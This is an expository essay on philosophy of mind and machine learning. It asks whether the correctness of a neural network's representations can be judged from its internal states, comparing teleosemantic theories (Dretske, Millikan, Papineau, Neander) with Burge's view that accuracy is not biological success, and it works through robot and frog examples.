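# Whether the correctness of learned representations can be judged on internal terms

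## What it means for a representation to be correct

A representation, such as a street map, stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Most cognitive scientists hold that brains contain many representations, often unconscious, such as states of the visual system that stand for edges, faces or distances and guide what an animal does next. Machine learning engineers use the word more loosely, often for any intermediate state of a neural network, as Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), whereas philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for states that help to explain what a system does. Only the stricter usage involves correctness. A state that stands for something can misrepresent it, so there must be a standard for what counts as a mistake.

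Philosophers disagree about what sets the standard of correctness for a representation. Teleosemantics, a family of theories, derives the standard from functions, usually ones that natural selection or learning has fixed. Tyler Burge holds that accuracy in perception is a standard in its own right and not a kind of biological success. Anyone judging a neural network without known correct answers will hope for a test based on the network's own states. Both Burge's standard and such a test can be called "internal", but in different senses.

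### An obstacle detector

Suppose a small wheeled robot feeds each camera image to a neural network as a grid of brightness values. A state *r* in the middle of the network rises when an obstacle is near, and the robot brakes when *r* is high.

Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with each image. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. One unit computes the larger of 0 and x₁ − x₂, and its neighbour computes the larger of 0 and x₂ − x₁. Inputs of 1 and 0 produce activations of 1 and 0, while two equal inputs produce 0 and 0. The two activations are therefore equal exactly when the two inputs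 are, and later parts of the network can use this. The state *r* is an activation of this kind, or a pattern of several.

A learning procedure sets the robot's weights. It starts from random ones, runs the network on images that people have already labelled, and computes the training loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels. The procedure usually reduces the loss by gradient descent, which works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with more images. After many thousands of rounds, the robot brakes in front of crates, and *r* now rises when crates appear.

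Suppose *r* goes high in front of a puddle, with nothing standing on the floor for five metres. If *r* stands for a near obstacle, it is wrong. Whether *r* is correct has little to do with whether it is useful or common. If someone disconnects the brakes, *r* becomes useless, but it is still correct when it rises in front of a crate. If the robot encounters a grand piano for the first time and *r* climbs higher than it ever has, that value is unusual but correct. Errors can also be common, since *r* might be wrong most of the day in a building with wet floors.

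In philosophers' terms, the *content* of *r* is what it represents as being the case, here that an obstacle is within two metres. Its *correctness conditions* are how the world must be for it to be right; for perception the usual terms are accuracy or veridicality conditions. A *misrepresentation* is a state whose correctness conditions the world does not meet. The state that carries the content is the *vehicle*, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers who study the insides of trained networks use the word "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content. The difference matters here because a vehicle by itself, such as an activation of 0.83, is neither right nor wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the same point about beliefs: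 whether the belief that today is sunny is true depends both on the weather and on the belief being about sunshine rather than heat.

A mismatch is a misrepresentation only if the network already represents the property. Before training, *r* varies without any relation to obstacles, and a high value over an empty floor is not a mistake because *r* does not yet represent anything. On Harding's account, a network does not represent a property unless its activations carry information about it, and even then a single activation can misrepresent the property by leading the rest of the network to the wrong answer.

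### Why correlation leaves no room for error

For *r* to stand for obstacles, it must be capable of being wrong about them, so it isn't enough that *r* rises and falls with them. Smoke goes with fire in the same way, but it can't be wrong about fire. If a stage machine produces smoke without fire and a spectator runs for the exit, the error is the spectator's.

In *Meaning* (1957), Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. Spots cannot mean measles in a patient who doesn't have measles; Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor is mistaken and there are seats to spare. Representation has to be like the bell, because a representation must be able to be wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who wanted to explain content in terms of information, started from a relation like the one between spots and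 measles. On his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and is certain to obtain given the state and suitable background circumstances. This makes misindication impossible, so Dretske had to add something to his account to allow for error, and he chose functions.

Perhaps the definition is merely too strict. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the possibility that some looser notion of information, one that does not entail truth, could sit closer to representation. The looser notion in common use is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

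$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise on learning the value of X, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Suppose that half of the robot's images contain a near obstacle, and that *r* has only two values, high for nine in ten of the images with an obstacle and low for nine in ten of those without. The mutual information is then about 0.53 bits. If the two values of *r* are swapped, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, but the robot, with its brakes wired as before, now drives into crates and stops in empty corridors. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. This person reaches to the left for a cup on the right, even though the states of their visual system carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's.

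Mutual information is also not enough on its own to define correctness, because it is measured across activations on many inputs, whereas a representation can be mistaken on a single input. Harding notes that mutual information is trivial for a single activation, since a value that never varies carries no information about anything.

A causal version of the idea also fails to account for error. Suppose that the content of a state is whatever causes it, and that Joan, who forms cat-beliefs when she sees cats, forms one when she sees a small fox. Small foxes are now among the causes, so the belief must have been about cats-or-small-foxes all along, and Joan has made no error. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. By the same reasoning, *r* stands for an obstacle or a puddle, and the robot can never be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,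 explaining how a state gets its content and explaining how it can be in error are a single task. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies the problem to a recent claim that large AI models converge on one picture of reality. The evidence for that claim is that different models arrange their activations in similar ways, but this shows only covariance, which cannot distinguish an accurate state from an erroneous one.

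### What fixes the conditions, and how to tell whether the world meets them

Suppose somebody measures the floor and confirms that there is nothing for five metres while *r* is high. Then *r* is wrong only if it stands for obstacles. It might instead stand for a large dark patch in the lower half of the image, and since the puddle has produced such a patch, *r* would be right. Measuring the floor more accurately would not settle which of these *r* stands for.

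The first question is what in the network, its history or its surroundings fixes the correctness conditions of *r*, making it a state about obstacles and not about dark patches. Part of this question is why *r* should count as representing anything at all. Williams and colleagues ask of networks in general whether the content of a vector of activations depends on its relation to the inputs or to the behaviour it causes. Teleosemantics and Burge's account of perception are answers to this first question. The second question is how anyone can tell, on a given occasion, whether the world meets the conditions, and answering it requires instruments. Either question can have an answer while the other has none. If the robot's makers could simply decree that *r* is about obstacles, that would answer the first question, but it wouldn't help anyone detect an obstacle in fog.

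Researchers read a network's states mainly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover some property from the activations. They pair each image's activations with its true label, fit the probe to some of the pairs and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that it is less clear what else this shows, and Baker and colleagues add that a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format without the system using it. A probe can also be confident but wrong, for example by giving "obstacle" a probability of 99% when the image shows a puddle. Harding measures how informative a single activation is for a given probe by how sharply the probe's prediction favours one label, and notes that this is independent of whether the label is true.

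Where both the reading and the truth are matters of probability, error comes in degrees, and researchers often measure it with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a true distribution p and a guess q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the chance of an obstacle in scenes like the present one is 0.7 and the guess is 0.5, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping them can change its value. A guess of 0.7 when the true chance is 0.5 gives about 0.087 nats.

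The formula can be used whether or not p is the true probability. If p is the true chance of an obstacle, someone must have examined floors to find it. But Harding also uses the divergence to compare a probe's predictions before and after an experimenter alters an activation, which doesn't involve examining floors. A small divergence means the predictions are accurate in the first case, but only that they changed little in the second.

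### Two senses of "internal"

A standard may be internal in the sense that it does not derive from success in meeting a need or goal. It may also be internal in the sense that the system could check whether it is met from its own states and inputs, without independent access to what it represents. Writers easily confuse the two senses, but the robot example shows that a standard can be internal in one sense and not the other.

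Whether a representation is correct is independent of whether the behaviour it guides succeeds. If the puddle lies at the top of a wet ramp, the robot avoids a skid by braking for an obstacle that isn't there, even though *r* is wrong. Baker and colleagues describe how such errors can be routinely useful. An animal may do best with a predator alarm that errs towards false positives, since fleeing needlessly does far less harm than missing a predator. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. It serves a driver who keeps to the highways, while a flawless map misleads anyone who holds it upside down. On these grounds Yetman rejects Harding's proposal that the criteria for a representation should include a capacity to misrepresent, which is supposed to explain a system's failures.

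These cases show only that accuracy and success can diverge. They give no reason to think that a representation could do without a standard of accuracy, since calling the map wrong about the side streets already applies one. They also don't refute theories that derive accuracy from success. A teleosemanticist can accept that the two diverge, however often, and still hold that past successes are what made the state about predators. Burge denies that accuracy can be derived from success, but examples of robots that succeed by luck don't settle whether he is right.

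But if Burge's view is right and extends to the robot (a large assumption), the accuracy of *r* is internal in the sense that it doesn't derive from success. Even then, the robot could not reliably check that accuracy using only its pixels, weights and activations. Suppose a crate a metre from the camera is replaced by a painting on the floor that produces exactly the same pixels. With the same weights, the network's activations will also be the same, so any test that uses only these must give the same result both times, although *r* is right about the crate and wrong about the painting. A second camera would expose this painting, but the same argument applies to any pair of scenes that the two cameras cannot tell apart.

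For the reverse case, suppose the robot has a bumper with a switch in it, and *r* counts as right whenever the switch stays open for the next two seconds. The robot can check this standard from its own records, but the standard measures only practical success at avoiding bumps. It is a poor measure of accuracy, since *r* meets it in front of every puddle. By contrast, the robot can't check the training loss once it has left the workshop, because the loss needs labels and the corridor has none.

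A test can be internal in both senses. The network might compute a second estimate of distance from how fast objects grow in successive images, and compare it with *r*. This test uses neither bumps nor a tape measure. But a puddle that makes one estimate wrong may make the other wrong in the same way, so the two would still agree. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the two estimates tend to fail on different occasions, and the robot's own records are not enough to determine that extent.

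## Correctness as the fulfilment of a function

A heart that stops pumping fails at its function, although a heart isn't about anything. Teleosemanticists try to explain misrepresentation as the same sort of failure. Suppose a state in an animal's brain has the function of occurring when food is near. On their view, the state is incorrect if it occurs when no food is near, because it has failed at that function. In general, a state whose function is to indicate a condition, or to fit behaviour to it, is correct when that condition holds. The theory therefore needs an account of functions that does not already rely on meaning or on a purpose in somebody's mind.

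### Functions as selected effects

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Most teleosemanticists explain this by history. Pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, which is part of why animals still have hearts, whereas the noise made no difference. On Karen Neander's influential 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organ's function is to do what earlier organs of its type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the animal's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on their genes) and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Functions of this kind are called selected effects.

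Defining a thing's function by its history allows for malfunction. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because what earlier glands did explains why this one exists. If its function were just whatever it is now disposed to do, its failure to secrete melatonin would not count as a malfunction. Some philosophers add that only recent selection counts, since penguins' flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight but do not malfunction by being useless for it. These norms do not imply that a gland morally ought to do anything, and teleosemanticists regard them as descriptive.

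A trait can have a function that it almost never fulfils. Ruth Millikan's example is sperm. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but their function is to fertilise eggs, because the few successes explain why sperm exist. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, applies the point to vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes (Papineau doesn't claim that they are). If looking up needlessly lowers a monkey's fitness by one unit and missing an eagle lowers it by a thousand, a call that is right once in a hundred times still does about ten times more good than harm, and all of the good comes from the occasions with an eagle. The call's function is therefore to signal eagles, even though ninety-nine calls in a hundred are false. Fulfilling a function also doesn't have to help the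 animal every time. De Souza Filho (2024), in *A Teleosemantic Response to Burge’s Attack on Semantic Reductionism*, notes that the contribution to fitness has to hold only over the system's history as a whole.

Dretske and Papineau allow that learning, as well as natural selection, can create functions. Others extend the idea to competition between connections in a growing brain. Whether adjusting a network's weights to lower a training loss also creates functions is a further question.

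Selected effects make Joan's mistake about the fox easy to describe. Foxes may cause her cat-belief, but if the belief's function is to occur in response to cats, then one caused by a fox has failed, even if foxes fool her every evening. The main attraction of teleosemantics is that it accounts for error without assuming that anything already has a meaning.

Papineau argues that any satisfactory theory must avoid such an assumption. An English sentence means what it does because speakers associate it with a thought. If that thought got its meaning from another thought that interpreted it, the explanation would never end. Papineau still holds that a representation needs an interpreter, but he takes interpretation to consist of action. A monkey interprets the eagle call by looking up, which is not another thought whose meaning needs explaining.

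This standard is not internal in either of the two senses. Unlike Burge's standard, it derives from practical success, but that success was mostly the animal's ancestors', and an animal can't consult its ancestry to check its own states. A frog that formed by chance, identical molecule for molecule to an ordinary one, would have no selected effects. On the usual form of the theory, it would therefore have no representations, which many philosophers find incredible.

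### Three accounts of one frog

Philosophers usually test these theories with the example of a frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. A classic 1959 study by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues credited frogs with bug detectors but noted that any small moving object easily fools them. Withrington mentions in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that a dangled bit of meat was enough. Suppose a dark pellet flies past a frog. The frog's visual system goes into the same state, *s*, as when a fly passes, and the tongue comes out. Whether *s* is mistaken depends on its function, and Dretske, Millikan and Neander identify that function differently.

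Dretske looks at what a state has the *function* of indicating, since a state can fail to fulfil its function. In the version of his account based on learning, a state acquires this function in stages. For example, a rat might have an inner state C that occurs whenever a lamp is lit. At first C has no effect on what the rat does. Pressing a lever brings food only when the lamp is lit, and over many trials the rewards link C to the pressing movement. The link forms because C indicates that the lamp is lit, since pressing in response to a state that occurred at random would not have reliably brought food. Conditioning has thereby made C a cause of the movement and given it the function of indicating that the lamp is lit. As Stich summarises Dretske's view, an indicator with such a function is a representation, and one that shapes behaviour in this way is a belief, or at least a proto-belief.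 If sunlight later triggers C while the lamp is off, C fails to fulfil its function and misrepresents the lamp as lit.

If a frog's snapping is innate, natural selection must have recruited *s*, and it's hard to say what it recruited *s* to indicate. Dretske saw the problem in a simpler organism. Certain ocean bacteria, which live without oxygen, contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into water containing oxygen, which kills them. This is an error if the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, because the magnets indicated oxygen-free conditions by indicating the direction of the field.

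In 1986 Dretske responded by restricting determinate content to animals that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If an animal has only two fixed ways to detect something, say by magnetism and by dim light, its state might just stand for magnetism-or-dim-light. But if the animal can always learn another way, there is no fixed list of signs for the state to stand for. Under this requirement, *s* has no determinate content in a frog with an innate detector, and there is no fact about whether the frog errs when it snaps at the pellet.

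Dretske later relaxed the requirement, but his demand that a state guarantee whatever it indicates is still a problem. If specks of dirt sometimes drifted past ancestral frogs and set off *s*, then *s* didn't guarantee food, and it's hard to see how selection could have favoured it for indicating food. It did more or less guarantee that something small, dark and moving was there. To get "food" as the content, Dretske would have to count the absence of dirt among the background conditions, and critics have attacked his use of such conditions. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that the attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails, but that the way it fails suggests a better theory.

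Millikan treats a representation as a message that passes from a producer to a consumer, where selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the motor mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue. The content of *s* is the condition that *s* had to correspond to, on past occasions, for the consumer to do what explains its survival to the present day. The tongue fed ancestral frogs when *s* coincided with food at the right place and time, so *s* means that there is frog food there. The theory does not require *s* ever to have guaranteed anything. When a pellet triggers *s*, *s* is mistaken because a pellet is not food.

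Considering the consumer also helps with the difficulty about the bacteria. Light from a fly strikes the frog's retina on each successful occasion, but it can be excluded from the content because it doesn't feed the frog. Oxygen and gravity are harder to exclude, because frogs needed both to benefit from a catch. Several of Millikan's interpreters answer that the content of *s* includes only conditions specific to *s*, and oxygen is just as plentiful when *s* is absent.

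For Millikan, states correspond to the world according to a rule, not a list of pairs. The direction and length of the run in a honeybee's waggle dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, so a dance can have a definite content even if no bee has danced exactly that way before. According to Millikan (1989), a new item like this derives its function from the device that produces it. The device has the function of bringing about some result and normally does so by producing items of this kind.

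Papineau's version is also consumer-based. If a state R leads a consumer to behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. When a thirsty person drinks from a glass, the purpose of the thirst is to get water into the body, and the belief that leads the person to drink represents that the glass contains water. The belief is correct even if a diseased stomach makes the water useless. The consumer need not produce movement. In human vision, mechanisms that detect edges pass their output to mechanisms that construct whole objects, and a state of the edge detectors represents an edge because the object-constructing mechanisms treat it in a way appropriate to edges.

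Papineau takes the purpose of the frog's prey-catching system to be catching flying insects, so *s* means that a flying insect is in a certain direction. He agrees with Millikan that the snap at the pellet is an error. But the dangled meat makes *s* true only on Millikan's account, because it is good food for a frog but not a flying insect.

Neander looks instead to the producer, the frog's visual system, and asks what it has the function of responding to. Responding to a thing means being caused by it to do something. Selection can favour only dispositions that ancestral systems really had. Ancestral visual systems responded to small size, darkness and motion but weren't sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. The response spread because flies were nutritious often enough, but on Neander's theory *s* doesn't represent nutrition. It represents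 something small, dark and moving. The pellet fits that description, so snapping at it involves no error.

A producer responds to light on the retina as well as to the object, so Neander adds a second condition. If selection favoured a system for producing a state in response to both, the state's content is the object if selection favoured the response to light *because* it was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. This lets her identify the content as the object in the pond without appealing to the consumer.

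Neander's theory still allows for mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, and the state that causes this misrepresents them. But on her theory, a healthy frog in a pond full of pellets makes no such mistakes. Papineau traces this result to an assumption he rejects, that a trait in a healthy animal can't malfunction merely because its environment is unhelpful. The sperm example supports him to some extent, since a sperm that never meets an egg fails to fulfil its function without being defective. Neander can accept this, however, and still hold that what a visual state is about depends on what the visual system can detect.

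| Theory | What fixes the content | Content of *s* | Snap at a pellet | Snap at dangled meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | What the state has the function of indicating | Not determinate | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Millikan | What the consumer needed in order to succeed | Frog food | Error | Correct |
| Papineau | What ensures that the consumer achieves its own end | Flying insect | Error | Error |
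| Neander | What the producer has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct, if the meat is small, dark and moving |

The frog's present brain and the pellet are the same in every row. Some philosophers turn to the sciences that study frogs to choose between the theories. Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World* (2012), calls the usual appeal to intuition dubious and proposes an empirical test instead. He and Neander argue that the contents Millikan assigns fit badly with mainstream theories of vision, which hold that a visual system represents surface features such as size and motion before it represents anything as edible.

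Withrington reads the same biology differently. Jörg-Peter Ewert and David Ingle, on whose experiments Neander and Schulte rely, wrote that toads and frogs recognise *prey*, using small size and motion as signs of it. They never said that frogs recognise nutritional value. Withrington concludes that content must meet two requirements, one about benefit to the consumer and one about what causes the producer to respond. On this view the frog represents a prey animal, so its snap at the pellet is again an error. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, doubts that functions of this kind explain anything in the science of the mind. If she is right, the success of that science gives little support to any of the rival functions.

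### Indeterminate content

Jerry Fodor used the frog to object to the whole approach. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Then every ancestral frog that benefited from snapping at one also benefited from snapping at the other, and biologists can describe the detector's function either way. The content of *s*, and whether it misrepresents the pellet, would depend on which description they preferred, even though the theory was meant to ground error in nature.

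The theories of Millikan and Neander each give a definite answer because each singles out one part of the causal process. But similar choices arise within them. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, uses dragonflies to distinguish two kinds of indeterminacy. A set of neurons fires when a small target crosses a dragonfly's view, and the dragonfly then pursues the target and catches it about 95% of the time. Suppose the prey are all mosquitoes. Horizontal indeterminacy concerns which stage of the causal path the firing represents, for example the mosquito or the pattern of light on the eye. Appealing to the consumer settles this in favour of the mosquito. Vertical indeterminacy concerns which *property* of the mosquito the firing represents. The mosquito is nutritious, small and free of poison, and each of these properties helps to explain why catching it benefits the dragonfly.

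The vertical problem can make content absurdly specific. Millikan holds that a male hoverfly's mate detector represents female hoverflies. Neander objected that only matings with fertile females that lived long enough to reproduce explain why the detector exists, so by Millikan's own criterion it should represent fertile females that won't soon be eaten. Millikan answered that the detector isn't sensitive to any signs of fertility or survival. But Withrington points out that Millikan understands sensitivity as mere correlation, and the detector's firing was correlated with both fertility and survival on the occasions that explain why it exists.

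Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the benefit lies entirely beyond what the animal can detect. The kimu are simple creatures, some of which have a mutation that makes them approach red things. These kimu climb hills at dawn towards the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things produce in them means that a place is free of snorf. Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Papineau replies that we intuitively imagine the kimu as more complex than the story makes them. If their eyes also helped them find apples and avoid blood, the condition for success in all these pursuits might well be redness, and on his theory the state would then represent redness. If the state only keeps them away from predators, it is not so strange to read it as being about predators.

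Papineau borrows Neander's notion of a specific function to limit the indeterminacy in the frog case. Catching insects leads to swallowing them, swallowing to nutrients in the blood, and nutrients to offspring, and *s* might be about any of these. But a heart still does its own job, pumping blood, when the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. In the same way, the prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog can't swallow. So *s* is about what makes for a catch. This rules out contents such as "stomach filler" but leaves open which property of the thing caught *s* represents.

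Artiga offers the best reply to that remaining question. From all the properties that help explain the consumer's past success, he selects the one that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why a thing has wings, is small and contains nutrients, whereas being small doesn't explain why it contains nutrients, nor does containing nutrients explain why it has wings. The dragonfly's neurons therefore represent a mosquito. The choice no longer depends on anyone's preferred description if, as Artiga assumes, facts about what explains what are objective.

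Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and much else, so the content is a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper and so on. This is again a disjunction, but a harmless one, because it includes only the kinds of insect that fed ancestral dragonflies. Pellets aren't included just because they trigger an animal's detector. Artiga concludes that toads snapping at pellets and bits of cardboard falsely represent a fly.

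His reply solves the vertical problem only for those who already think a state's content depends on its consumer. Someone who agrees with Neander that a visual state can't be about more than the visual system responds to has no reason to start from his list of properties. Others accept that a frog's states are somewhat indeterminate, much as the word "bald" is vague, but argue that the indeterminacy needn't spread to human beliefs. They can still say that the frog makes mistakes. An experimenter's hand is not food, an insect or a small dark speck, so a brain-damaged frog that attacks it is wrong on Millikan's, Papineau's and Neander's accounts of content.

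## Burge's case that accuracy is not biological success

Dretske, Millikan, Papineau and Neander disagree about what a frog's visual system is for, but they all explain error in terms of function. Tyler Burge thinks this confuses inaccuracy with biological failure. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), a study of how animals come to represent the physical world, he argues that a perceptual state can be inaccurate without any biological failure. His main argument is in the chapter "Biological and methodological backgrounds".

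Burge agrees with his opponents that natural selection shaped the visual system, that many perceptual states have biological functions, and that accurate perception usually helps an animal survive. But he objects to explaining accuracy *as* the fulfilment of a function, a project he calls deflationism. In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente finds three arguments against deflationism in the chapter, which concern the motives for the project, the mismatch between accuracy and fitness, and the difference between perceiving a thing and merely reacting to it.

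Burge argues that the notion of representation doesn't need to be reduced to biological function to be legitimate. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used it to give explanations of vision that others can test and improve, and he thinks a central place in a successful science is about the best justification a notion can have. Philosophers who want the reduction often start from a sense that it is mysterious how a brain state can be about anything, but Burge doesn't find this mysterious.

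Even so, somebody might want to know what representation consists in. Vicente points out that a philosopher can try to reduce psychological properties to biological ones without finding them mysterious, to learn how far the sciences form a unity. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, distinguishes explaining representation from getting rid of it. Physicists treat time as a basic notion, but people can still ask what time is. These replies give reasons to attempt a reduction, but Burge's point removes one reason for thinking that it must succeed, since its failure wouldn't threaten representation if representation is already respectable.

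### The root mismatch

Burge's central argument is that there is a "root mismatch" between error in representation and failure of biological function. A trait adds to fitness through its practical effects on survival and reproduction. Accuracy is a relation between a state and what it represents, and does not by itself benefit an animal. A hare that sees a fox accurately but sits still gets eaten. Hares survive by running, so Burge takes the biological function of a predator detector to be setting off avoidance behaviour. Selection favoured the structures behind perception because their results were good enough for survival, not because they were accurate.

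Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, reconstructs the reasoning step by step. In a shortened form, and with Burge's conclusion about teleosemantics added, it runs:

1. Being accurate does not, by itself, further an animal's fitness.
2. A capacity of a trait is one of its biological functions only if the capacity furthers fitness by itself.
3. So being accurate is not a biological function of perceptual states.
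4. According to teleosemantics, being accurate is the fulfilment of a biological function.
5. So teleosemantics is wrong about accuracy.

Burge supports the argument by imagining a rabbit-like animal whose danger detector goes off far more often than there is danger. The animal bolts each time, which keeps it strong and agile and so makes it more likely to escape when a predator does come. When the detector goes off in an empty field, the animal misrepresents its surroundings, but according to Burge there is "no biological sense in which the mechanism failed". The mechanism exists to help the animal avoid predators, and the exercise from a false alarm helps it do that.

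Burge's animal benefits from every false alarm, whereas false alarms slightly harmed Papineau's vervet monkeys. This makes it harder to say that anything has gone wrong biologically in Burge's example.

Vicente finds that it doesn't help to reply that the animal may not be in error. The reply is that its state might represent a nearby noise, and there may well have been one. But shadows and sudden changes of colour also make such an animal bolt, so its state seems to represent something more general, such as a sudden change in the surroundings. Whatever the state represents, it could sometimes occur when nothing of the kind has happened, and the run would still do the animal good.

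### Whether a function must help by itself

Graham agrees that accuracy by itself does nothing for fitness, but he denies that a function has to contribute to fitness by itself. Matching a background is no benefit by itself, since an animal in a lightless cave gains nothing from its colour. But a polar bear's white fur matches the snow, which hides the bear from its prey and helps it catch more food. Matching the snow is therefore one of the fur's functions.

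The heart is an even plainer case. Pumping a fluid is a mechanical process, and it benefits an animal only because the fluid carries oxygen and the vessels lead to the muscles and the brain. Biologists explain how an animal survives and reproduces by breaking it down into parts, much as one explains a car factory by what happens at each point on the assembly line. They count as a part's function whatever it contributes, given what the other parts do. If a function had to further fitness by itself, only things like feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing would count, and biologists don't use the word that way.

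The requirement would rule out even the function that Burge gives to a predator detector, since starting a chain of avoidance behaviour doesn't help an animal whose legs fail.

Even if Burge gave up the requirement, he would find it hard to maintain that a hare's running contributes to its survival but its accuracy does not. Suppose that two hares each bolt ten times a day, equally fast. One has a detector that always fires when a fox is near but also gives many false alarms, while the other's detector fires at random. The hare with the random detector will probably die sooner, though the two differ only in how well the firings match the presence of foxes. Graham makes the same point by asking whether one would rather walk towards a cliff guided by accurate or inaccurate representations. He also quotes the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, who writes in a textbook that vision is useful "precisely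 because it is so accurate".

Graham's reply makes the animal in the empty field look less troubling for teleosemantics. He argues that one mechanism can have several functions, as a tongue serves for both eating and talking. The detector may function both to make the animal exercise and to represent danger. On the afternoon in question it fulfils the first function and fails at the second, so there is a biological failure after all. He compares the detector to an imaginary organ that becomes healthier each time it produces sperm. If one day's sperm fertilise nothing, it would be absurd to say that no function has failed merely because the organ is healthier.

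Graham suspects that the exercise distracts from the issue. If the animal stayed just as fit without running, a sprint across an empty field would be a failure. Selection tolerates such failures because they do little harm, but missing a predator can be fatal. Accuracy therefore matters to the explanation of the detector, which helps the animal by firing when danger is present. To show that accuracy isn't a function, Burge would need an animal whose survival doesn't depend on accuracy at all. The rabbit-like animal isn't one, because if its detector missed every predator or represented each one in the wrong place, it could run into a fox however fit it was.

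A teleosemanticist can also resist the argument at its fourth step, which describes Dretske's theory better than Millikan's or Papineau's. For Millikan and Papineau, a state is accurate when the world meets the condition that successful responses depended on in the past, not whenever its effects are beneficial. If hares survived by running because there were foxes, the alarm is about foxes and is false in an empty field, even if the run does the hare good. Burge's animal complicates this reply because its ancestors benefited from the exercise as well as from the escapes, and such a theory has to explain why only the escapes determine the content.

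### Two functions from one process

Vicente concedes more to Burge than Graham does. He accepts that selection acts only on what a representational state makes the body do, so accuracy is, strictly speaking, never a selected effect. He contrasts accuracy with the match between a chameleon's skin and the surface it is on, which selection favoured directly. He also agrees that a state can represent badly while its effects remain beneficial. But he rejects the assumption that every biological function must be a selected effect.

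Vicente takes his alternative from Dretske, on whose theory selection recruits an inner state to cause a movement because the state indicates some condition. Vicente argues that this single process gives the state two functions, causing the movement and indicating the condition. Similarly, when an engineer builds a temperature detector into a thermostat, the detector acquires the functions of switching the heating and indicating the temperature. Either function can fail while the other succeeds. In Burge's animal, the alarm causes running, as it should, but doesn't indicate what it should. Error and benefit can therefore occur together even if both functions are biological.

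This seems to require a time when the detector made no mistakes, since otherwise there would have been nothing reliable to recruit. Vicente answers that a satisfactory degree of correlation was enough. If the detector occasionally fired without cause before its recruitment, those firings were not errors, because it did not yet have a function. Anyone unconvinced by this can adopt Millikan's theory, which allows the detector to have been unreliable from the beginning.

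Vicente admits that his reply may force philosophers to reconsider the definition of a function as a selected effect, but it isn't clear that they need to. The comparison of the two hares suggests that a detector's match with foxes affects survival in the same way as a chameleon's match with a leaf. Neither match does anything by itself, and each helps because of what else is present. So selection can favour the match in the hare if it can favour the one in the chameleon.

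Vicente also objects to Burge's treatment of simpler states. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) writes that the first inputs to a perceptual system "function to correlate" with features of the environment, although they have no accuracy conditions. But correlating with something does as little for fitness by itself as representing it accurately does. If the mismatch prevents accuracy from being a biological function, it must also prevent correlation from being one, yet Burge thinks biology is enough to account for merely sensory systems. Burge allows that a biological function can *involve* detecting something, as long as it doesn't consist in detection alone. The same allowance would let a biological function involve accuracy.

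So the mismatch argument doesn't establish that accuracy cannot be a biological function. It doesn't follow that accuracy *consists* in fulfilling one, and Graham is prepared to accept that content doesn't reduce to function. He claims only that, as a matter of evolutionary fact, reliably accurate representation is one function of human perceptual systems. This claim presupposes a standard of accuracy. A state can have the function of representing danger accurately only if it represents danger, and Graham leaves open what makes it do so. Dretske's appeal to a function of indicating danger is more ambitious, because one can describe that function without mentioning content, and it is supposed to explain where the content comes from. Graham's reply therefore removes an obstacle to teleosemantics without supporting it.

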